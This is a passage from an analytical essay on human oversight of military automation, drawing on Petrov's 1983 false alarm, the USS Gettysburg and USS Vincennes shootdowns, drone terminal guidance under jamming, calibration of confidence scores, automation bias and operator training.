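The systems engineer David Woods stresses the ability to stretch beyond planned limits. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) distinguishes this from rebounding after a shock and from robustness, the ability to withstand a wider range of shocks. These qualities can conflict. For example, composite power poles are more robust than wooden ones but make rebounding harder, according to Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, which applies his ideas to military energy supply.

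In December 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen responded to the first strike by an American carrier group in the Red Sea sooner than the group expected. The group adapted by using returning strike jets and tankers as extra air defenders. It could do so only because it had aircraft to spare, which fits the argument in Woods (2019) that people must invest beforehand in their ability to handle surprise. But the change also surprised the captain of the cruiser in charge of air defence, and a few hours later the cruiser shot down one of the group's own jets.

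### What people can and cannot notice

Engineers can build checks for some failures into the software. The table describes a system that has no such checks and treats every signal it receives as genuine.

| Failure | What a person may notice | What a person may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming (radio noise that drowns out a signal) | Several drones losing video over the same valley | Whether jamming, distance or a fault caused one particular loss |
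| Lost link | From another drone's video, where the first one went | Whether the drone is still following the right target |
| Spoofing (false signals that a receiver accepts as real) | A position that does not match the landmarks | A position that drifts slowly |
| Damaged sensor | Known friendly aircraft that stop answering | A fault that comes and goes |
| Deception | A launcher with no wheel tracks or crew near it | A decoy whose makers added the tracks |
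| Conditions unlike the training data | Dust, snow or an unfamiliar vehicle | Which of these changes the model's output |

A drone that flies straight for five minutes at 20 metres per second should be about 6 km from its launch point. An operator who sees a position 9 km away therefore has good reason to suspect spoofing. If the enemy instead shifts the apparent position by one metre per second, the error after five minutes is 300 metres. Misjudging the wind by one metre per second would produce the same error, so the crew would probably blame the wind.

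Unfamiliar conditions make a model's failures hard for operators to predict, because people and models find different images difficult. An operator may worry about snow that hardly affects the model and overlook a change in camera angle that ruins its output. The operator's advantage is knowing things the image does not show, such as what the enemy would plausibly do.

### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and four more followed. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*.

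Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana caused the alarm. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into infrared sensors meant to detect hot missile exhaust.

Petrov expected the United States to begin a war with a massive strike, so a launch of five missiles did not fit. He also knew the warning system well, because he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning it, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). The system had entered service before it was fully ready. In an interview quoted by The Register (2013), he recalled writing the operating procedure for such an alarm. The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he found such a clean result suspicious.

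The equipment was working, so checking it could not reveal the error. The sensors had detected bright infrared light, and the software had misidentified its source. Petrov needed separate evidence, and other specialists told him that they had registered no missiles. If they were using ground radars, this was weak evidence at first. Those radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, compared with 30 from the satellites, so they could not have detected a real missile for about the first 15 minutes.

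Petrov's case shows that a person can catch a grave machine error, but not how often people do. With one success in one attempt, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. Petrov later put the odds at 50-50. He believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have passed the alarm on.

It is also uncertain how much depended on him. The BBC says Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had confirmed the attack. But at least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and there is evidence that Soviet plans required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before any launch. Forden and colleagues consider the launch arrangements of the time unclear and think the alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically.

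Miller (2021), a political scientist, argues that Petrov might not have hesitated if the warning system had been highly reliable and well tested. Petrov doubted the alert partly because the equipment was new, and an officer who had seen years of correct alerts would not have had that reason for doubt.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

The cruiser USS Gettysburg controlled air and missile defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, its crew mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18s for Houthi anti-ship missiles and fired at both as they came in to land. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The second crew saw the hit, accelerated and watched the next missile burn out and pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

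The Navy published its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members stepping in to stop a mistake).

#### Failing equipment

The full report also describes a long record of equipment failures. Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026) reports that the watch officer's logbook contained an average of eleven faults a day in the cruiser's system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) during the week before. In the last five hours, the system failed and needed resetting five times, and nobody told the group's commanders. Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage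 so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that no mechanical failure contributed, but it also lists the IFF malfunction among the causes.

The watch changed while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF fault and saw the jets as unknown contacts. The fault could have greatly changed how they should have interpreted a contact that showed no friendly reply. Suppose that friendly jets are four times as likely as missiles to appear on that approach, and that missiles never reply to an IFF query. If IFF fails to show a friendly jet's reply 1 percent of the time, a contact with no reply has a 96 percent probability of being a missile. If it fails 30 percent of the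 time, the probability is 45 percent. A watch that assumed the first failure rate when the second applied would be almost certain that the contact was a missile, when it was more likely to be a friendly jet.

#### Crew practice

Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strike and had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which did not include the plan for defensive aircraft. Some believed every friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

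Other evidence indicated that the first jet was not a missile. It was flying at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators concluded sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him regain situation awareness.

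The group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts unless a superior forbids it. This puts the superior on the loop, so silence has the same effect as agreement. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, argues that the method works best when the picture is clear and every system is working, and that the known faults called for tighter control. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the group.

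Earlier research found that the Navy taught crews of Aegis ships such as Gettysburg to expect faulty equipment, but this general scepticism did not make up for the missing report of a specific fault. Petrov knew how his system worked and that it was immature, whereas the new watch did not know the state of theirs. He could also wait longer. Officers who believe a missile is about to hit their ship have a strong reason to fire, so they need to know about a fault before the contact appears.

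Neither case provides an error rate. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by then, and there is little public information about the friendly aircraft that crews correctly did not fire on.

### Autonomy when the link fails

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links of small attack drones. An operator who flies by live video often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, where the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. Developers have responded with AI terminal guidance. The operator selects a target in the video, and software on the drone follows it from frame to frame and steers towards it. This last part of the flight needs no radio link, so jamming no longer stops the attack.

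A fictional drone attack in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) shows what an operator can and cannot control. The operator keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over friendly troops, because both armies use similar vehicles and the software cannot tell them apart. Near the enemy, the operator locks on to an armoured vehicle and confirms the attack. The video cuts out several hundred metres before the target. The operator can then no longer abort the attack or tell whether the drone is still on course, why the link failed or whether the software is working. A teammate watching video from a second drone reports that the vehicle has stopped.

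Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 60 of 100 attacks. A drone flown by hand hits its target 70 percent of the time if the link holds and never if the link fails. In 5 of the 100 attacks, the target turns out in the last seconds to be friendly or civilian, and an operator who still has video always turns the drone away.

| | Flown by hand | With terminal guidance after link loss (60% hit rate) |
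|---|---|---|
| Hits on intended targets | 27 | 61 |
| Hits on wrong targets | 0 | 2 |

In this example, autonomy more than doubles the number of successful attacks, which makes the system more resilient to jamming. But it also means that the crew can't correct a wrong choice of target after the link is lost. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often wrong targets appear, so it might be acceptable against vehicles in an empty field but not on a road that refugees use.

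Before take-off, people must decide matters such as what the drone should do if dust hides its target, because searching for another vehicle is much more dangerous than trying to find the same one again. The operator also needs to know which software version the drone carries, since an update may change what it does in that situation.

### Skill loss and fallback capacity

Software that lets fewer people do more work also reduces what a staff can do without it. The share of normal work that they can sustain by hand is

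(people available × manual output per person) / normal output

A comparison from the 18th Airborne Corps suggests that 20 people with AI can do work that once took 2,000. If the software fails, those 20 can sustain about 1 percent of the work by hand, assuming each is as fast as one of the 2,000 was. If lack of practice has halved their manual speed, they can sustain 0.5 percent. Training another 180 people to step in would raise the share to 10 percent if all 200 worked at the original speed.

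A cell that normally handles 1,000 target nominations a day could still handle ten by hand, which may be enough if the staff choose them well, for example by prioritizing launchers that are about to fire. The greater danger is that commanders keep expecting 1,000 and the staff meet the demand by approving targets without checking them.

Recovery can also take much longer than the failure. While the software is down, work piles up, and the staff can clear it only with capacity they do not need for new work:

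time to clear the backlog ≈ length of failure × share of capacity normally in use / spare share

After a six-hour failure, a cell that normally uses 80 percent of its capacity needs about a day to clear the backlog, while one that uses 95 percent needs nearly five days. Targets also move or change use during the delay, so some of the backlog may be worthless by the time the cell reaches it.

Manual skill may be lost more because new operators replace experienced ones than because people forget. An analyst who once built target folders by hand can probably do it again, slowly, but a successor who has only approved software-assembled folders may not know what a good one contains and may be worse at noticing software errors. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an opinion article, argues that armed forces should slow the retirement of older stand-alone equipment and train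 people to navigate, communicate and fight without networks. One reason it gives is that skilled operators are more likely to notice failures that raise no alarm. The article reports no measurements of skill loss, so it cannot show how much practice would be enough.

Keeping older equipment and training crews in manual methods cost money and take time away from learning the new system. They also cannot replace every automated function. A crew cannot calculate an interception by hand in eight seconds, so missile defence needs another automatic system as a fallback, preferably one that does not share the first system's radar or software.

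### Designing for recovery

The watch team on the Gettysburg needed to see that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was failing, but a missing reply could not show them that. An IFF system could check itself by regularly querying aircraft whose identity the crew already knew, such as the ship's own helicopter. If 30 percent of replies went missing at random, ten queries would reveal at least one failure 97 percent of the time. The screen could then show whether a contact had not answered or the ship could not query it reliably.

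The same fault undermined a default meant to be safe. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the incident, Gettysburg's missile system automatically queries a target before each launch and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly code. When IFF fails, the system receives no code, so it no longer blocks the launch. A safer design would require a second confirmation after a fault, perhaps a call to the carrier to ask which aircraft were landing. That could delay a shot at a real missile, so the requirement might have to lapse when impact is seconds away. Designers have to state which danger a default is meant to prevent.

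Crews need to practice manual modes under the conditions in which they will use them. One official in the Truman group said two days of joint training had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else. A useful exercise would be to switch off IFF without warning and have the crew identify aircraft by route, height and radio. Repeating it across a change of watch would show whether the outgoing crew tells the incoming crew about the fault.

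Spare staff help for a similar reason. Someone without a console to operate could keep the list of current faults and aircraft still in the air, and challenge a decision to fire that conflicted with it. This person would look unnecessary in quiet weeks, so an efficiency review might well remove the post.

Reports of near misses matter only if they lead to changes. Gettysburg's crew logged the IFF faults, but the next watch identified aircraft the same way as before. There had been an earlier warning in the same sea in February 2024, when a German warship fired at an American drone by mistake and missed only because of a technical malfunction, according to Business Insider. After the December shootdown, the Navy discovered that the IFF problem affected other ships too. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting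 Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

Blame can stop such reports. Petrov was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook and kept silent for ten years. He believed investigators had wanted a scapegoat for hardware that had entered service too early. On the Truman, by contrast, investigators found that members of the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be correcting the problem, and accounts of the shootdown ended up on social media.

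## Displays, explanations and deliberate pauses

A system can have the right information and still fail its users if it displays that information where nobody looks. This happened in 1988 on the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system that Gettysburg carried 36 years later.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

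| | What Aegis recorded | Where the crew could see it | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet | As a number on small console screens | Falling, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Console screens and large screens | 445 to 450 knots |
| Identification code | Mode III only, which civil and military aircraft both use | Console screens | Mode II, a military code |
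| Route | Inside an airway 20 miles wide, 3 to 4 miles from its centre | A large screen, which showed the airway as a single line | Off the usual airline route |

A misleading signal first led the crew of the Vincennes to believe that the airliner was an F-14. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s answered identification friend or foe (IFF) queries with a particular Mode II code. One operator sent these queries from a control unit that covered a fixed range and did not follow the selected aircraft. The operator selected the airliner at take-off and did not change the range setting for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew away, the unit kept querying the area around the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator saw the code and announced an F-14, although the main computer never linked that code to the airliner. A colleague then labelled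 the airliner's symbol "F-14" on the large screen, where nothing indicated how weak the evidence was.

The captain and senior officers watched four large screens, which could not show the aircraft's current altitude. To learn whether it was climbing, someone had to read the altitude on a console, remember it and compare it with a later reading. The spoken altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then an operator began to report a descent, and the captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later.

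There are three explanations for the false descent. Navy medical specialists thought that stress had led the operator to unconsciously distort the data to fit the expected attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigation also considered it possible that the operator had confused altitude with range, which really was falling. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, blames a change of track number. The computer first listed the airliner as 4474, then as 4131. By the time the captain asked about 4474, that number belonged to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier, so the captain got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. The investigation's timeline gives this some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew remembered. However, one wrong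 answer would not explain why the operator kept reporting a descent as the airliner came closer.

Whichever explanation is right, an upward arrow beside the aircraft on the large screen would have contradicted the reports of a descent, but it might not have saved the airliner. The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not decide the matter, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was approaching and did not answer warnings.

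People cite the case as an example both of bad display design and of a crew rejecting correct machine output. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* took the second view when the findings leaked. Kahn and colleagues do too, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. But Crowe wrote that Aegis was never advertised as being able to identify a type of aircraft. It provided an altitude, a speed and a code, and people had to work out from these what the aircraft was.

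The operators who had the right altitude in front of them and reported another can fairly be accused of rejecting correct output, but the captain cannot, because he left the console numbers to operators better trained to read them. The chief air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on the console directly ahead, but later explained, "I reacted to people". The F-14 label, however, came from accepting a machine's signal too readily. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft to be an airliner but, according to Cox, did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture.

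The investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, but recommended that the Navy consider changing the design to show altitude on the large screens and make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. The Navy also began a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace to this incident and the earlier attack on USS Stark. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's prototype displays, which were meant to help officers recognise familiar situations and compare explanations for what they saw. Baseline tests had shown that existing systems served even experienced decision makers poorly.

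### Three levels of transparency

The computer on the Vincennes reported measurements. Newer systems also propose actions, so users need information about the proposal as well as the situation. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory divide this information into three levels. The first is what the software is doing or proposing, the second is why, and the third is the outcome it predicts and how uncertain that prediction is.

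Suppose software proposes sending drone 3 to look at a bridge. A first-level display shows the drone, the route and the destination. A second-level display also shows that the software chose drone 3 because it has a thermal camera and enough fuel. A third-level display adds that the drone should arrive in 12 minutes, with a 30 percent chance of losing its link on the way. An operator who knows that the enemy moved a jammer last night can challenge the 30 percent estimate, which the first-level display doesn't show.

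*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* describes a typical test. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and the software recommended a first and a second plan for every mission. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency. In IMPACT, a research programme on such tasks, people were better at accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones when the display was more transparent, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. This means that they did not simply become more trusting.

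*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) likewise reports better team performance and better-calibrated trust in both IMPACT and an interface for infantry working with a ground robot. The researchers tested displays they had developed themselves, so independent tests would be valuable.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that giving participants more information about an agent can bring benefits without increasing their self-rated workload. Adding uncertainty to the display did not increase trust any further. A display of uncertainty should lower trust in weak advice as well as raise it in strong advice, so the lack of a further increase is not a failure.

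Other results are less favourable. In one of two US military experiments on complacency, showing people the software's reasoning made them less complacent, but adding information that made the situation ambiguous made them more complacent and worsened their performance. They may have fallen back on the recommendation when they could not make sense of the extra information. In the second experiment, where people knew more about the task environment, the reasoning made little difference. Designers therefore have to test each added item and time how long people take to read it. The missile crew in the earlier example had eight seconds for judgement, and reading two lines of reasons could use up half of that.

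### What "90 percent" should mean

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so about 90 of every 100 identifications marked 90 percent should be correct. An officer can use a calibrated score to decide whether to approve a strike. If wrongly approving a strike is 12 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, as the careful reviewer's threshold implied, the officer should approve only if the chance of being right exceeds 12/13, or 92 percent. A score of 90 percent falls short of that, which is a reason to get more evidence. If the target is a launcher about to fire, a wrong approval might be only 2.6 times as bad, and 90 percent exceeds the required 72 percent.

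Calibration can fail in a new theatre because developers adjust the scores using data from somewhere else. Suppose a model was trained on data from open desert and is now used in a city, where delivery lorries resemble launchers. It might rate another 100 objects as 90 percent likely to be launchers when only 70 are. The officer would then be wrong to approve a strike even under the looser standard, but the screen would still show 90 percent.

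Soon after arriving, staff can check for this problem by verifying 50 objects with that score. If the score is still accurate, about 45 should be correct, and there is a 1 percent chance that fewer than 40 will be. If accuracy has fallen to 70 percent, that chance rises to 92 percent. Until staff have done this check, the display could mark the scores as untested in the area.

A score can also be right on average and still mislead. Suppose 80 of the 100 identifications come from daytime images, of which 76 are correct, and 20 come from night images, of which 14 are correct. In total 90 are correct, which matches the 90 percent score, but an officer on the night shift is working with 70 percent accuracy. Calibration also does not guarantee that a score is useful. If 60 percent of the objects in an area are launchers, a model that gives every object a 60 percent chance of being a launcher is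 perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone choose between them.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose that military software give a confidence level and reasons for each recommendation, and that it have less authority when the situation becomes more uncertain. They simulated a planning cell that weighed civilian harm against military advantage. When uncertainty was high, trust collapsed before the controls could reduce the software's role gradually, so the software lost its authority abruptly. No people took part, and the result depends on the equations the researchers chose for trust. But the simulation identifies a risk that designers could test with real staff, which is that the safeguard could hand them a lot of work just when uncertainty is high.

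### Explanations and counter-evidence

The wording of a system's advice can affect people before the system explains anything. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. A later review found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. A display that lists a building's features may therefore leave more room for judgement than one that reads "strike", though it also gives the user more work.

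An explanation is meant to let people compare the machine's reasons with what they know. If a recognition aid highlights the eight wheels and long tube that led it to label a vehicle as a launcher, an analyst may see that the tube is a drainpipe on a lorry. The evidence that this works is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more. Earlier experiments found that explanations tend to increase trust. In the Israeli strike experiments, more detail also made people less reluctant to accept a machine source.

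Explanations raise unwarranted trust when they sound equally good whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a machine is right 80 percent of the time, and an analyst is convinced by 90 percent of its explanations for right answers and 80 percent of those for wrong ones. A convincing explanation should then raise the analyst's confidence in an answer only from 80 to 82 percent. If the analyst can check the explanations against the image, and is convinced by only 30 percent of those for wrong answers, confidence should rise to 92 percent. Explanations are therefore most useful to people with the knowledge and time to check them, and may only make the advice more persuasive to everyone else.

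Counter-evidence, by contrast, gives people reasons to doubt the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who call such signals "defeaters". An undercutting defeater challenges the basis of the advice, for example by warning that the picture behind a "barracks" label is 12 years old. A rebutting defeater supports a different answer, for example by showing a local listing for a clinic at that address. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias, because these show the user the contradictory evidence.

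So far, the case for defeaters is mainly an argument about design. Proponents accept that too many signals could overload users or become formalities they ignore, as commanders reportedly did with alerts about old data before Minab. A defeater that appears on 300 of 1,000 nominations and takes two minutes to consider would take up ten hours of staff time. If it covers 30 of the 50 wrong nominations, nine out of ten warnings will concern a correct target. That may still be a good use of ten hours, but reviewers will need to know in advance how many warnings to expect to be false, or they may decide after the first few that the feature is broken.

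### Judging first, reflecting and waiting

Other designs change when or how a person can accept advice. Jovchevski and colleagues call this "epistemic friction", meaning features that make people think before they accept a machine's answer. They distinguish two forms of automation bias that such features could reduce. In the weak form, people follow the machine without looking at easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they see the evidence and defer to the machine anyway.

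Deference is sometimes sensible, because a machine that is much more accurate than the person will usually be right when they disagree. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a person can reasonably keep trusting a system after one apparent error, but they object to continued deference as errors accumulate. They also argue that a good track record cannot by itself justify a decision that may kill someone, because the person is there to consider the reasons in that particular case. This is a moral argument. A force that cared only about the number of errors might accept more deference, provided it had measured the error rates of both the machine and the person in current conditions.

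The simplest form of friction is to hide the advice until the person has judged the case. The person then cannot anchor on the machine's answer, and any disagreement is visible. In the experiments by Berger and colleagues described earlier, people who had already reached the right answer usually kept it when the machine contradicted them. However, the person must do the whole job, and if each unaided judgement takes ten minutes, 1,000 nominations take 167 hours. A staff could instead hide the advice for a random 50 nominations, which would take about eight hours, keep people in practice and show how often they agree with the machine before seeing its answer. This method works only partly if the machine has already chosen which objects appear on the screen.

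Reflection prompts ask the user to examine the advice after seeing it. Jovchevski and colleagues mainly propose a "reflection machine", software that asks the user why the system gave its answer, what else could explain the evidence and what the system might have overlooked. In a targeting cell, it might ask an officer what they would expect to see if the building were a school. The tool is intended to support judgement at critical points, not to add another layer of approval. The paper cites early work in medicine and public safety suggesting that such tools can strengthen critical thinking, but it reports no error rates from military use.

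One objection the paper answers is that people might also rely too much on the reflection machine. It argues that this danger is smaller because the tool asks questions and does not supply facts. That seems too optimistic, since "Have you considered that this may be a clinic?" suggests a fact, and an officer may take the absence of such a question as a sign that there is no problem. Another objection is that officers will learn to type whatever gets them past the prompt. The paper agrees that this could happen, and recommends varied follow-up questions that depend on the substance of the answer. These take longer to answer, and the paper accepts that the method does not suit decisions that people must make within seconds.

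A forced delay, such as an "approve" button that stays inactive for 30 seconds, is cruder. It prevents reflexive clicking but does not make anyone look at new evidence. In the experiments on rare targets described earlier, slowing people down did not solve the problem of missed targets. Delay did not help on the Vincennes either. The captain had announced that he would fire at 20 miles but held back because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals typical of a fighter. During this extra time, he received the false reports that it was descending. Waiting would have helped only if someone had used the time to read the altitude or call the frigate.

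Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on the target. It reduces expected harm if

chance that the target is wrong × share of such errors that the delay catches × harm of a wrong strike

is greater than

chance that the target attacks during the delay × harm of that attack

If 5 percent of nominations are wrong and a ten-minute check would catch a fifth of those errors, the check would prevent a wrong strike in 1 percent of cases. It is clearly worthwhile for a storehouse that will not attack anyone in those ten minutes. But if there is a 30 percent chance that a launcher will fire in that time, and the two harms are equally bad, the delay allows on average 30 times as much harm as it prevents. A fixed delay for every target would therefore be a poor rule. A better design would require the check by default and let an officer skip it by recording what the target is about to do. Commanders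 would have to watch how often officers use this exception, because many targets may look urgent on a busy day.

### When the output is fluent text

A recognition aid usually attaches a label and a score to each object. A language model can instead combine a dozen observations into one paragraph, in which a guess reads like a well-supported fact. If a summary makes five independent statements about a site and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59 percent. The wording may not show which statement is weak. A user can ask the model for its reasons, but the answer is more generated text, which may not describe how the model reached its conclusion. If the model states its own confidence as a figure, that figure needs the same field testing as any other score.

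Gaube and colleagues regard models of this kind, and AI agents that act on their own over several steps, as a new challenge for oversight because of their scale, complexity and opacity. They suggest that effective oversight may be impossible unless the system communicates its uncertainty. In text, the system could do this by citing a source for each claim, which the report on the Chinese ship did not do. It could also show the separate claims before the overall conclusion, so that an analyst could begin to form a judgement first. Both changes would lose some of the speed that makes summaries attractive.

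Jovchevski and colleagues think language models can also be part of the remedy. A model can ask open-ended questions that adapt to the user's answers, and they cite 2026 work on chatbots that use Socratic questioning to encourage reflection. They expect developers to limit false statements by restricting what the model can talk about and checking its responses. But they warn that the user and the model may adapt to each other over months, until the questions become shallow or merely confirm what the user already thinks. An afternoon's trial would miss this, so testers would have to return after several months of use and check whether the questions still lead officers to change wrong decisions.

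## Training, authority and staffing

Even on a well-designed display, a warning helps only if the officer who reads it knows what it means, has time to look into it and can reject the target without being penalized for it.

Each shortfall compounds the others. Suppose officers recognise 80 percent of the wrong nominations they examine properly, have time to examine 70 percent properly, and are willing to reject 60 percent of those they believe are wrong. If these three rates are independent, the officers will stop about 34 percent of the errors. Training that raised recognition to 95 percent would increase this to 40 percent, while raising willingness to reject to 95 percent instead would increase it to 53 percent. In this example, a force that only trains its staff addresses the smallest of the three shortfalls.

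### Users, design and organisation

In their study of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, divide the causes of automation bias into user, technical design and organisational factors.

Tesla's driver assistance is an example of a user problem. In 2016, a few weeks before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, the company's president wrote that he had become so comfortable with the system that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Few people could have known the product better. Tesla later recalled two million cars and added more alerts through a software update. Drivers received a written summary, which was easy to ignore, but no training or test.

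The Boeing 737 Max shows that a design change can leave even well-trained users unprepared. Boeing added software that adjusted the aircraft's handling but did not explain it well to pilots, who did not react as Boeing had assumed when it went wrong. Two crashes killed 346 people. A recognition model can change much more often than an aircraft's controls, and each update may change where the model is weak, so a crew's training can suddenly become out of date. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, with requalification where the technology makes it necessary. For a recognition model, this could mean showing crews the images on which the old and new versions disagree.

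Organisational causes of accidents include doctrine, staffing and habit. Patriot crews, for example, were taught to trust the system. Case studies can show that such a cause contributed to an accident, but not how often the same cause is present when no accident happens, so they are a weak guide to which of the three a force should spend its money on.

### What training can change

Most calls for training begin with general AI literacy. Owen Daniels, also of CSET, argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that service members must be able to recognise when they should not delegate a decision to a machine. The evidence that general AI knowledge gives people this ability is mixed. In the nine-country aircraft survey, low scorers with more AI background were better at choosing which advice to take. Among the West Point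 cadets and civilians, however, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Both studies measured what people already knew and did not test the effect of a training course.

Staff cannot learn where to look for errors from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, and 30 of the errors are among the 100 nominations made in dusty weather. Staff with time to investigate 100 nominations in depth would examine about 5 errors if they chose at random, but 30 if they knew that the model does badly in dust and chose the nominations made in those conditions. They can learn about this weakness only from tests of that model or from people who have used it.

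The evidence for practice with feedback is somewhat stronger. Among the human–AI experiments described earlier, results were better in those where participants learned whether they had been right, although other differences between the experiments might explain this. Real strikes seldom provide such feedback, so training would have to use past cases with verified answers.

Letting trainees experience system failures has more direct support. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare computer failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though the training did not eliminate insufficient checking. The experiment was small, took place in a laboratory and did not follow participants for months. The effect may fade if the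 system then works correctly for several months, so a force that relies on this method needs to find out how soon to repeat the training.

Drills without the system are meant to preserve manual skill. Kahn and colleagues describe concern about the loss of such skill in aviation following the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the crew stalled the aircraft after the autopilot switched off. Automation has made flying much safer, but it also gives pilots fewer occasions to take control in difficult conditions. The claim that targeting staff lose skills in the same way is still an inference.

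Some military courses address human bias. The US Joint Special Operations Command developed training on cognitive bias and included it in mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026). The Army revived a school for red teams, where students learned to look for alternatives to a plan and for mistaken target identifications. Its first course ran for about six weeks in 2023, but the Army later stopped funding the instructors. The inspector general's review does not report whether graduates of these courses made fewer mistakes.

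Even excellent training cannot make up for wrong evidence. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners may have been watching the same people, in which case the second report added little to the first. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions, but argues that a person should still make the decision in close combat.

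### The power to say no

In Kirkuk in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. Ellison saw panic on one man's face and told the squad to hold fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

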